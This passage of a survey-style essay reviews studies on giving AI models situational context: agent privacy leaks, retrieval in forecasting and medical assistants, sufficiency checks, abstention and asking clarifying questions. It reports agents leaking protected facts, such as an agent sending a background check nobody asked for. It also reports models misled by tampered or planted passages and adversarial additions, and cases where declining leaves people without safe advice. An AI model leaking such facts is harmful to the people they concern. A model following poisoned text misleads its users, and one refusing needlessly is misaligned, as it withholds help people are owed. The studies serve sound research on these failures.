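Giving a model context is also a flow of information. If the doctor pastes the story into a public chatbot, a technology company receives it on the company's terms. The fact might well improve the chatbot's answer, but that does not settle whether the doctor should supply it. A designer could subtract a penalty for disclosure from the value of a fact, much as Dong and colleagues subtract one for the user's time. But part of the harm would fall on the partner, who is not there to agree to the disclosure or refuse it.

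### Whether agents respect it

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested whether agents share information they should withhold. A language model wrote scenarios from court cases, privacy laws and earlier tests, and marked which facts the agent could share and which it had to withhold from particular people. The model then judged the withheld facts in the roles of three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept a fact as protected only if all three judged that sharing it would be wrong. They then placed the facts in working copies of applications such as email, calendars and Slack.

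In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The files the agent has to read also contain a sensitive background check. GPT-6 Astra included the background check in its message, although nobody had asked for it.

The table shows five of the 12 agents, each a model combined with the software framework that runs it. A leak means that at least one protected fact reached someone who should not have had it.

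| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 97% | 44% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99% | 94% | 98% |

These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and did not tell the agents which facts were protected. The differences between agents are more informative. All of them completed nearly every task, but some leaked more than others, so skill at a task is a poor guide to whether an agent will leak. The same model also leaked more in one framework than in another.

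The type of information also made a large difference. On average, the agents leaked 85% of the protected personal preferences and 77% of the booking details, but only 29% of the social security numbers and 17% of the credit card details. Contextual integrity is mostly about facts whose sensitivity depends on who receives them, and the agents seem worse at protecting these than facts that are sensitive almost everywhere.

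Agents' tendency to overshare is not fixed, and better design can reduce it. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, ran a similar stress test on 15 agents and found that three lightweight interventions each cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points, while the agents also included more of the information they were meant to share. Without these interventions, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%. However, both tests measure what an agent sends out. An agent that never leaked would still have read the background check, and the man who asked his doctor to turn off the scribe objected to having it listen at all.

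### Leaving the decision with a person

Holders of this view would have the model supply general knowledge and a person apply it to the case. Ms. Davis's doctor could ask a model what commonly makes blood sugar rise, and what help exists for people caring for a relative, without mentioning her or her partner. The doctor would then combine the answers with what she had said in the consulting room. But the model would have no information about Ms. Davis, so it could not warn the doctor if the chosen plan did not suit her.

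People can also judge how far to trust the source of an account in ways that records seldom support. A clinician interviewed by Weir and colleagues relied on a patient's daughter-in-law more than on the patient's son, because the son tended to side with his mother and was not always realistic. The clinicians considered meeting in person essential for complex decisions and more effective than searching the record.

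All this assumes that the person deciding knows the case. Doctors often miss the circumstances that matter, as the studies with actors showed. Knowing a patient for years can make this worse, because the doctor's picture of the patient can go out of date, just as an assistant's stored profile can. One of the Dutch specialists had long treated a woman with metastatic breast cancer who had always wanted every possible treatment. She kept postponing her next chemotherapy, and eventually admitted that she did not want any more. The specialist then realised, "I had never directly asked her if she still wanted to continue treatment."

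The arguments therefore support giving the decision to someone who knows the circumstances, who may not be the professional in charge. An emergency doctor who met a patient ten minutes ago may have less information about her life than a system that has processed her whole file. If only the patient, a relative or a nurse knows the deciding fact, reserving the decision for the doctor will not help unless that person tells the doctor. Whether people with the final say catch a model's mistakes is a separate question for experiments.

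## Whether added context improves answers and decisions

Supplying a model with documents or records, or having it ask questions, rests on the assumption that it does better with more of the right facts. Decision theory supports this for someone who reasons correctly. Under the value-of-information formula, an extra fact can never make that person's decisions worse on average, apart from the time or money spent getting it, because they can ignore it. Language models do not always reason correctly. Retrieved text clearly helped them in some experiments, but in others they did worse with it than without it.

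Forecasts are a good place to start. A forecast is a decision about which probability to give, and events later show how good it was without anybody's opinion. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score:

B = sum over outcomes of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome, and o is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three candidates 70%, 20% and 10%. If the first wins, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If the third wins, it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34. For yes-no questions, many researchers count only the "yes" outcome, which halves the score, so results from different studies are often not comparable.

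The score can also measure the value of evidence. Someone who thinks a yes-no event has a 50% chance expects to score 0.25, counting only the error on "yes". If a news search is equally likely to move their estimate to 80% or to 20%, and those estimates are accurate, they expect to score 0.16 after searching, so the search improves their expected score by 0.09.

### Forecasting with and without news

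Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *Forecast-Dojo* with 12 recent models. The models forecast 230 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on what will happen, and made forecasts for each event on several dates. All the events opened and closed between March and May 2026, after the models' training data ended. In one condition, the models answered in a single step from training alone. In the other, they could run code, search 18.8 million news articles and read them in full, but only articles dated on or before the day of the forecast.

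| Forecaster | Brier score, no tools | Brier score, with tools | Top choice correct, no tools | Top choice correct, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 40.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 34.3% | 47.7% |

All 12 models improved on both measures with tools. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Four models did worse than that without tools, but all 12 did better with them. None did as well as the betting market, whose prices scored 0.498, although traders may have had information that was not in the news archive.

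Tool access also allowed code and several steps of work, so the table alone cannot show that the news made the difference. The timing of the gains is better evidence that it did. Forecasts with tools improved as each event unfolded, while forecasts without them stayed about the same. Between one forecast date and the next, the score improved by 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

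In a version where the models kept notes from one date to the next, those that recorded more of the new evidence improved more (a rank correlation of 0.74). The number of searches was less closely linked to improvement (0.31). With only 12 models, both figures are rough. Keeping notes cut the cost of research, but six models forecast better with them and six forecast worse.

These results are strong evidence that retrieval helps when the deciding facts are recent and published. The researchers kept only events on which the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast, so the gain would be smaller on a random sample of questions. Private facts are a more extreme case, because no amount of training gives a model a particular patient's latest kidney result. If a decision depends on that result, looking it up must be able to help. It is harder to say how much it helps in practice, since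 the search may miss the result or the model may misread it.

### When the news misleads

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with Reddit posts instead of news. They gave nine open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, 216 yes-no questions from Polymarket. About half the answers were yes. A forecaster who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. Retrieval improved the scores of eight of the nine models. The largest proportional gain was for Qwen3-32B, whose score fell by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179.

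Retrieval improved accuracy on questions about sports and awards but reduced it on entertainment, where eight models together gave 31 fewer correct answers. Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would be number one that week. Most songs never reach number one, so models without retrieved posts usually answered no and were usually right. With retrieval, they read posts by excited fans and treated the excitement as evidence that the song would be number one.

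*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gives some support for this pattern with larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7. Adding up to ten news snippets per question improved forecasts in areas such as finance and sports but made them worse in entertainment and technology.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) shows the size of the error most clearly. It studied fake news planted to mislead forecasting systems, but also measured how well small models forecast with genuine news. Only 15% of its 500 events happened. The models' average forecast was 20% when the search found no articles and 46% when it found three to five. For one Qwen model, retrieval worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Forecasting 15% for every event would have scored 0.127.

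With the articles, the Qwen model became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not, but its probabilities were far too high overall. A likely reason is that journalists write about things that might happen and seldom about things that won't, so many articles about a possible event make it look more likely than it is. A prompt that asked for calibrated forecasts brought the score back to 0.184, which was still worse than the score without retrieval.

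The song-chart forecasts gave too much weight to particulars and too little to general knowledge about how rarely any song reaches number one. This is nearly the opposite of the contextual errors described earlier, such as that of Ms. Davis's first doctor, who applied sound general knowledge but missed the particulars. A system that supplies situational context can therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

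### Guidelines for midwives in Zanzibar

In medicine, too, retrieval can lower the quality of answers. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) evaluated an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device, because clinics there cannot count on an internet connection. The system stores 87 guideline documents as 63,650 passages. For each question, it adds the three closest passages to the prompt of Gemma 4 E4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters.

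Ren used 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, each with a list of key facts that a good answer should contain, and questions from HealthBench, where doctors wrote the marking criteria. A language model marked the answers. On the Kenyan cases, the assistant's answers covered 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. On HealthBench, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 with a 33-billion-parameter model. The 0.10 drop is large, since models with roughly 33 billion parameters scored about 0.26 without retrieval.

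Ren attributes the difference to what the models learned in training. A large model has already learned most of the answer, so a passage adds little and may distract it. The small model has more to gain, but often fails to turn a good passage into specific advice.

Ren also argues that search is not the main problem, because the guidelines contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of the Kenyan cases. That figure comes from pooling the top 20 results of seven search methods, whereas the model received only three passages from one method. On these cases, those passages averaged about 2.1 on a relevance scale from 0 to 6, so much of what the model received was probably of little use.

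A comparison of two embedding models gives better evidence for Ren's view. Replacing the old model raised the share of relevant passages among the three from 27% to 40%, but under the original prompt the share of key facts in the answers stayed at about 12.5%. Even at 40%, most of the passages were irrelevant. Ren accepts that it is still unclear whether the small model is failing to use good passages or the passages contain little that helps answer these questions.

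Retrieving the right passage can greatly improve an individual answer. Ren described the same pregnant patient to the system in two ways, and the guidelines it searched contained a section on treatment both times. When the question mentioned "severe nausea", the search returned that section, and the answer included several suitable drugs. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search returned a definition and a student exercise, and the answer recommended an antiemetic without naming one.

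Ren keeps retrieval in the system for three reasons. A midwife can check an answer against the passage it cites. A model that stays close to its sources is less likely to make things up. And sometimes the collection holds a local protocol or a dose that the model never learned.

The first and third reasons are persuasive, and both would barely show up in average scores. The second has less support from the tests, because the share of potentially harmful answers was about 16% with and without retrieval. All of this evidence comes from benchmarks. A planned study with midwives in Zanzibar did not go ahead, so nobody knows whether the midwives would check the citations.

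### Told to answer only from the passages

A model can also do worse with passages than without them because of its instructions for using them. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how easily a model is misled by altered passages, and included some comparisons with unaltered ones. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 37 different factual questions, with repeats bringing the total to 147 runs in each condition.

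| What the model received | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true passages about something else | 0% | 100% |

Whenever the model had passages, it was instructed to answer only from them, or to reply "Not enough information" if they didn't contain the answer. It followed these instructions completely, even when that kept it from using knowledge it already had. Without passages, it correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it declined to answer the same question when the search returned nothing useful.

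The zero in the last row reflects the instruction, not a loss of ability. If someone asked about a company's refund policy and the passages were unrelated, the company would want the model to refuse to answer. The instruction lowers the score only when the model already knows the answer, as it did for most of these well-known facts. With private facts, the score in the first row would probably be close to zero.

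The six-point gap between the first two rows should also be interpreted cautiously because, as Fasolino points out, the conditions are not strictly matched. The closed-book runs had no passages, so their prompt told the model to use its own knowledge instead of answering "only from the passages". A fairer comparison would use one prompt throughout, perhaps telling the model to rely on the passages where they help and otherwise on its own knowledge.

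### Specialised clinical tools against general models

Tools that retrieve from good sources can still do worse than general models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer doctors' questions from medical literature and reference articles. On 1,000 test items, both tools scored lower than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nature Medicine published a revised version in 2026, with newer general models and the same overall result.

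This is some evidence that a specialised product is not automatically better than a strong general model. It is little evidence about the effect of retrieval, because the products differ from the general models in many other ways, including the underlying model, the instructions and the usual length of an answer. Researchers would have to run the same model with and without retrieval to isolate its effect, as Ren did.

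The choice of tests may also have favoured the general models, which could have seen some of the questions and answers in training. HealthBench seems to reward completeness more than it penalises errors. In Ren's results, larger models scored higher almost entirely because they covered more of the criteria. A tool that gives short, cited answers might therefore score lower. Medical exam questions already contain the facts about the patient, so they do not test whether a system would have found them.

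The comparison remains disputed. One reviewer of the paper's first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that its design, evaluation and conclusions contained "fundamental flaws", but accepted that strong general models may well score highly on standard tests. OpenEvidence has asked the journal to retract the paper.

According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a company blog post, doctors in the relevant specialty graded answers to real OpenEvidence queries for a later preprint, and OpenEvidence came out ahead on every measure. The queries came from people who had chosen to use OpenEvidence, which may have favoured it. Neither this result nor the earlier one settles whether retrieval helped.

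### Details that should not matter

Decision models give a probability to each of a fixed list of options, such as the tools an agent could use next. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how often irrelevant details mislead these models. They started with decisions that each model got right and chose the most probable wrong option as a target. Another language model then wrote additions that fitted the case naturally and left the correct answer unchanged.

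On a question about a definition in climate ethics, a system called Jev gave the correct option a probability of 97%. After the researchers added a sentence about the consequences for later generations, Jev chose a wrong option with a probability of 54%. The added sentence was on topic but did not change what was being asked.

With up to 64 attempts per decision, the researchers found additions that flipped 61.4 to 73.2% of the correct decisions, depending on the model. For Jev's choices of which tool to use, the figure was 86%. Even among decisions where Jev had given the correct option at least 90% confidence, the method flipped 46%. Three people checked a sample of 250 successful additions. For 91.6% of these, a majority judged that the addition was natural, left the correct answer unchanged and contained no decisive evidence for another option.

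These rates come from a determined search, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary background detail causes mistakes. A simpler test in the same paper gives a better idea. The writing model added one sentence without knowing the target, and this flipped 2.2 to 8.4% of correct decisions.

Even this figure is hard to turn into a net effect. It includes only decisions that switched to one particular wrong option, so the total number of new mistakes could be higher. But the researchers started only with correct decisions, so the figure leaves out any wrong decisions that the same sentences might have corrected. At least three of the four models were also small, with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

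Still, a few percent per sentence is a lot for a system that adds many sentences. A designer who puts a fixed list of facts about the person into every prompt therefore has a reason to keep the list short, but a shorter list is more likely to leave out the fact that matters.

### Conflicting sources and long inputs

Supplied text can disagree with what the model has learned or with other supplied text, and this can make the model fail. In Fasolino's tampering experiment, software made retrieved passages false by changing names or numbers or inserting a "not". Altering one of the three passages turned 36% of previously correct answers into wrong answers or refusals. Altering two raised this to 54%, and altering all three raised it to 72%. The model had been told to use only the passages, so it was not allowed to use learned knowledge that could have exposed the error.

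Sources can also conflict when no one has tampered with them. When Ren checked answers that contradicted their sources, 16 of the apparent failures came from guidelines that contradicted one another. Similarity scores cannot settle such a conflict, because two passages that recommend different doses of the same drug will both closely match the question. Someone has to decide which source takes priority, for example that a national protocol overrides an international one. The system also has to keep the source and date with each passage so that the model can apply the rule.

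Long inputs can make answers worse even when the sources agree. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models made better use of facts at the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle. When the document with the answer was in the middle of a set of 20, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than it did with no documents. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the study's numbers are mainly of historical interest.

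Recent examples have more specific causes. In the Reddit experiment, only R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a worse Brier score, which rose from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye, Dineen and colleagues suspect that its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence. On the tablet Ren tested, the graphics chip produced a stream of asterisks once the text passed about 5,000 tokens. Low-precision arithmetic caused the failure, and the same prompt worked normally on the main processor.

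Stronger models can also have trouble with long histories, as in the broken-leg test by Chao and colleagues. But that test did not separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the inference, so the models might have missed the implication in a short conversation too.

### Retrieving only when it helps

If retrieval helps with some questions and hurts with others, a system could decide for each question whether to use it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *R3AG*, propose a router that chooses between eight search methods and retrieving nothing. They train it partly on how relevant the documents are and partly on whether the model's answers were correct. They report that it beats the best single search method on three sets of factual questions.

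Ren's results suggest how much could be gained by choosing, for each question, whether to use retrieval. With a different small model, Gemma 3n, perfect choices would have raised the share of key facts from 30% to 35%. But the similarity scores did no better than chance at separating the questions that retrieval helped from those it hurt.

Models can also learn to make better use of what they find. Ye, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on transcripts of a larger one researching earlier events. The small model's Brier score with tools improved from 0.924 to 0.749 on 230 later events. Part of this gain may come from doing more research, because the trained model used its tools 3.7 times per forecast, up from 1.4.

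### What would settle the matter

Most of these experiments change several things at once. The forecasting study by Ye, Wang and colleagues added code and extra steps along with the news, Fasolino also changed the instructions, and the clinical tools differed from the general models in nearly every respect. Most of the questions are about general knowledge or public events, and almost none test whether a model changes its advice when the facts about a person change.

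A better trial would keep the model, the instructions and the question the same, and vary only the situational facts. Weiner and his colleagues did this with doctors when they sent actors with different versions of the same case. For a model, the painkiller question could come in three versions:

| What the model learns about the asker | Best recommendation |
|---|---|
| Has kidney disease | Paracetamol |
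| Has healthy kidneys | Ibuprofen |
| Has healthy kidneys and has just moved to Leeds | Ibuprofen |

The first two versions test whether the model changes its answer when it should, and the third tests whether it keeps its answer when it should, which is the half of the problem that Xu and colleagues studied. Researchers should count a set as correct only if all three answers are right, because an assistant that recommends paracetamol to everybody would otherwise get credit for a third of the answers.

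The trial should also vary how the fact reaches the model. Suppose a system gets 90% of the sets right when the fact is in the question, and 60% when the fact is in a long record that it has to search. The system loses those 30 points in finding the fact and picking it out from the rest. Another condition should leave the fact out, so that the system can succeed only by asking for it.

Some errors are far worse than others, so counting them is not enough. In the earlier example, for someone with kidney disease, ibuprofen was worth −20 and paracetamol 0.5, so recommending ibuprofen loses 20.5. Recommending paracetamol to someone with healthy kidneys loses only 0.5. A change to the system that prevents one error of the first kind is worth making even if it causes 40 of the second.

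Advice is harder to score than a forecast. Forecasting researchers can wait to see what happens, but in a trial of advice someone has to decide in advance which circumstances should change the recommendation and by how much. Experts largely agree about drug interactions, but they may not agree about whether a patient who is caring for a sick partner should start a demanding treatment. If they disagree, the trial would need to follow real people and record what happened to them.

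## Whether systems notice that context is missing

A system will ask for a missing fact, or search for it, only if it first detects that something is missing. There are two ways for it to fail at this. Sometimes the supplied text does not contain the answer to the question, and the model answers anyway. At other times the text answers the question perfectly well, but the best answer for this person depends on a fact that nobody has mentioned. The painkiller example can show both gaps:

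| Question | Supplied text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day? | Exercises for back pain | The answer |
| What can I take for back pain? | Dosing advice for ibuprofen | Whether the asker has kidney disease |

Missing answers are easier to study than unstated facts because anyone can check whether a text answers a question without knowing who asked it. Researchers have also measured missing answers more carefully.

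### When the text lacks the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied missing answers in systems that use retrieval. The team, mostly from Google, presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The paper counts supplied text as sufficient context if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer, and as insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Formally, the context is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text.

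Text can be relevant to a question but insufficient to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "page not found" error its number. A passage on what causes 404 errors is on topic but does not name the laboratory, while a passage that names CERN is sufficient. The room 404 story is almost certainly a myth, but the passage still counts because the definition of sufficiency requires only an answer that is plausible given the text, even if the text is false.

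A model may combine up to four facts, but it may not add links that are missing from the text. If the question is which country Bob lives in and the text gives only "Paris", the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the text adds that Bob took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

To label cases automatically, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro read each question with its text. They instructed it to list the smaller questions it needed to settle, including any about assumptions behind the main question, then answer them and give a label. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples, or 87% without a worked example in the prompt. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text scored 81%, but a system in use doesn't have the correct answer to look for.

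They then labelled three sets of questions. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, leaving out those built on a false premise. Many of the answers change over time, and each question comes with hand-picked web pages. They also used 500 questions each from Musique and HotPotQA, two widely used tests that often require a model to combine several facts. The text was sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions, but for only about 45% of those from Musique and 44% of those from HotPotQA.

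Models gave 20 to 40% more correct answers when the text was sufficient, according to slides by Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025), also titled *Sufficient Context*. When the text was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined to answer, especially on questions that needed several facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but it also got fewer questions right.

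When the text was insufficient, the large models still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly. They had learned some answers in training and could guess others, such as whether there would be a total eclipse in the United States that year. In some cases the text gave one of the facts needed for the answer and the model had already learned the others.

### Whether retrieval makes models decline less

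Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer fewer questions when given retrieved passages. The share declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident.

The instructions are another possible cause. The prompt for the runs with passages told models to write an accurate answer from the search results and never mentioned declining. In a separate experiment with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 3 7B, the prompts with and without passages both told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, which makes for a fairer comparison:

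| Model and question set | Wrong, no passages | Wrong, with passages | Declined, no passages | Declined, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Musique | 20.8% | 26.8% | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama, HotPotQA | 24.2% | 22.8% | 57.0% | 40.4% |
| Mistral, Musique | 63.6% | 59.4% | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| Mistral, HotPotQA | 60.4% | 44.2% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

Passages made the models decline to answer less often in three of the four rows, but wrong answers rose in only one. Most of the questions the models stopped declining seem to have been answered correctly. But the table covers all the questions, and the increase in wrong answers could be larger among those with insufficient text.

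Training the small models to decline did not work well. The researchers trained them on 2,000 examples, with the answer changed to "I don't know" in 400 of them. In one version, all 400 were questions whose text was insufficient to answer them. Llama then declined 39% of the Musique questions, down from 54% before any training, and its wrong answers rose from 27% to 36%. It declined even less when trained on the original answers alone, so the changed examples helped, but not enough to offset the training's general tendency to make it answer more often.

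All these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the strongest models of 2026. The closest study, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), tested small models. It paired each question with good passages, weaker passages that still mostly supported an answer, passages that lacked the answer, or a passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. The models were supposed to answer in the first two conditions and decline in the other two. Prompting did not make them decline reliably when the passage was misleading.

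A sufficiency check would not help with the misleading passages, because a passage that clearly states a false answer is sufficient by definition. The model can reject such a passage only by comparing it with something else. Two of the five methods in that study made this comparison by also running the question without any passages.

Medical exam questions can also test whether a model notices that an answer is missing. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same clinical reasoning, but the accuracy of leading models fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. The models may have relied partly on recognising a familiar answer in the list.

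### Deciding when to answer

A system could decline to answer whenever the text it has is insufficient, but it would then lose all the correct answers that models would have given anyway. Joren and colleagues use both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its own answer to decide when the system should answer, a method they call selective generation.

For large models, they obtained the confidence by asking for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and using the higher one. For small models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether its answer was correct. A cheaper model than Gemini supplied the sufficiency label. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the two signals into an estimated chance that the answer is right. With invented weights, it might look like this:

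s = −3 + 4 × confidence + label

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The label is 1 for sufficient text and 0 for insufficient text. If the model is 70% confident and the text is sufficient, s is 0.8 and the estimated chance is 0.69. If the text is insufficient, the estimated chance falls to 0.45. It is also 0.69 when the model is 95% confident and the text is insufficient, since the model may well have learned the answer in training. The designer sets a threshold, say 0.6, and the system declines to answer whenever the estimate is below it. A medical service could set a high threshold and accept more refusals, while a brainstorming tool could set a low one.

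Among the questions a model answered, the share it got right was 2 to 10% higher when the label was used with confidence than when confidence was used alone. The gain was more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. If that figure is in percentage points, it means three or four fewer wrong answers for every 100 questions asked. The largest gains, over 10%, came from the smaller Gemma 2 27B on the same set, when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. For Gemma on Musique, the fitted formula gave the label no weight and there was no gain.

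These improvements are useful but modest, and they come from withholding bad answers, so the user still has to get the missing information elsewhere. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that a system could also respond to insufficient text by retrieving more, which seems a better first step when more documents are available.

### How the check can pass and the answer still do harm

Suppose someone with kidney disease asks "What can I take for back pain?", and the search returns a passage recommending ibuprofen at the usual dose for adults with back pain. The passage contains a plausible and definite answer, so the rater labels it sufficient. If the model is 95% confident, the invented formula gives an estimate of 0.86, well above the threshold, so the system recommends ibuprofen.

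Better calibration would not solve this. In the earlier example, 98% of askers had healthy kidneys, so ibuprofen was the best choice for 98 people in 100. A perfectly calibrated model would give that answer 98% confidence, and the answer would pass almost any threshold. The rule is based on how likely an answer is to be right and doesn't account for how bad it would be if it were wrong. With the values used earlier, asking about kidney disease was worth 0.41 even though the answer would usually be no.

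A very high threshold wouldn't help much either, because it would make the system decline to answer. Declining is reasonable when the answer is missing from the text, but here it would leave 98 people without advice they could safely have had. When a fact is unstated, the system should usually ask for it.

Defenders of the sufficiency check can point to the example of Bob in Paris. Joren and colleagues treat an ambiguous question as lacking sufficient context until something settles which reading is right. "What can I take?" is arguably ambiguous in the same way, since "I" could be someone with or without kidney disease. The rater's instructions even include looking for assumptions behind the question, and a strong model might well list healthy kidneys among them.

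This is a fair reply, but a rater that applied it consistently would find almost every request for advice insufficient. The asker might also be pregnant, have a stomach ulcer or take a blood thinner, and, as with McCarthy's rowing boat, the list of exceptions may have no end. The system needs the value-of-information calculation to decide which of these to ask about, and a yes-or-no label for the text cannot replace it. The rater's 93% accuracy is also weak evidence here, because it was measured on 115 examples from sets of factual questions whose answers rarely depend on who is asking.

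Instead of asking a question, a model can sometimes give a conditional answer, such as "ibuprofen, unless you have kidney disease". This takes the user less effort than answering a question, but it protects only people who know they have the disease and read the whole sentence. The model also still has to identify kidney disease as relevant.

### Tests of asking

HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, comes fairly close to measuring how models deal with unstated facts. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test has 5,000 health conversations, most written by language models, and 262 doctors wrote the marking criteria. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as noticing when important clinical details are missing and asking for them.

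The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the average HealthBench scores of leading models had doubled within a year, but that the models still did not reliably seek missing context.

The newest claim, from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), is more favourable. Doctors compared replies from several models with replies that other doctors had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 replies, GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models or the doctors who wrote replies. Its training and instructions have probably improved in this respect. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the post does not give failure rates for the model or the doctors. The doctors were also replying to a written conversation, whereas in a consulting room they can ask a question and hear the answer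 in seconds.

A model can also do well on context-seeking without being good at finding unstated facts, because some health questions are obviously incomplete. "My child has a fever, what should I do?" gives neither the child's age nor the temperature. Missing context is harder to notice in a question like "What can I take for back pain?", which reads as complete. HealthBench also grades only one reply in each conversation, so it tests whether the model asks for context but not whether it uses the answer well.

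In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Johri and colleagues started from written medical cases and had a language model play the patient, so that the model under test had to ask for the history before making a diagnosis. Handler reports that performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions and manage incomplete information. The medical knowledge required was the same, and only the way of getting the facts had changed. But the models could have done worse because they didn't ask the right questions or because they didn't put the answers together, and they are old by 2026 standards. Handler also describes work by McCoy and colleagues in which models tended to commit strongly to one answer even when a case was highly ambiguous, which could make them less likely to ask for missing information.

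### What facts about the user are worth

A different test measures how much a model's advice improves when it is given information about the user. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive subjects. Each scenario pairs a question with a user profile of up to ten items, such as age, job, health and any history of self-harm. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love, and the profile says the user is 23 and anxious. Six models answered each question with and without the profile.

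GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. The average rose from 2.8 without the profile to 4.0 with it, a gain of 43.2%. GPT-4o's scores correlated closely (0.92) with those of human raters on 350 cases.

The judge always saw the user's full profile, even when the model had not. This is a sensible way to test whether an answer would suit the person, but it makes some of the gain almost automatic. One of the three scores rewards using the user's details, and a model that has never seen them can hardly do well on it. The result is good evidence that these models use personal facts when they have them, but weaker evidence that their original advice would have done harm.

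Wu and colleagues also built RAISE, a system that asks users for missing facts. Before anyone uses it, a search procedure tries different orders of questions on sample queries and stores the order that leads to the best answers for each. When a user sends a query, RAISE finds a similar stored one and starts asking questions in that order. After each reply, a second component decides whether RAISE has enough information to answer safely. RAISE increased safety scores by up to 31.6% over the same models without it, and asked 2.7 questions on average. That is encouraging, since a user might well put up with three questions about a serious problem.

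RAISE chooses its questions from the same ten items, so it cannot find out about anything that isn't on the list. "Health" is one of the items, but a person with back pain who says their health is good may not be thinking about their kidneys. A fixed list also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding what kinds of fact could matter, because the researchers have already done that.

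Half of the scenarios were real cases taken from Reddit posts, and the researchers kept only posts that revealed at least seven of the ten items. Only 0.4% of the material passed, which suggests that people leave out a lot of context.

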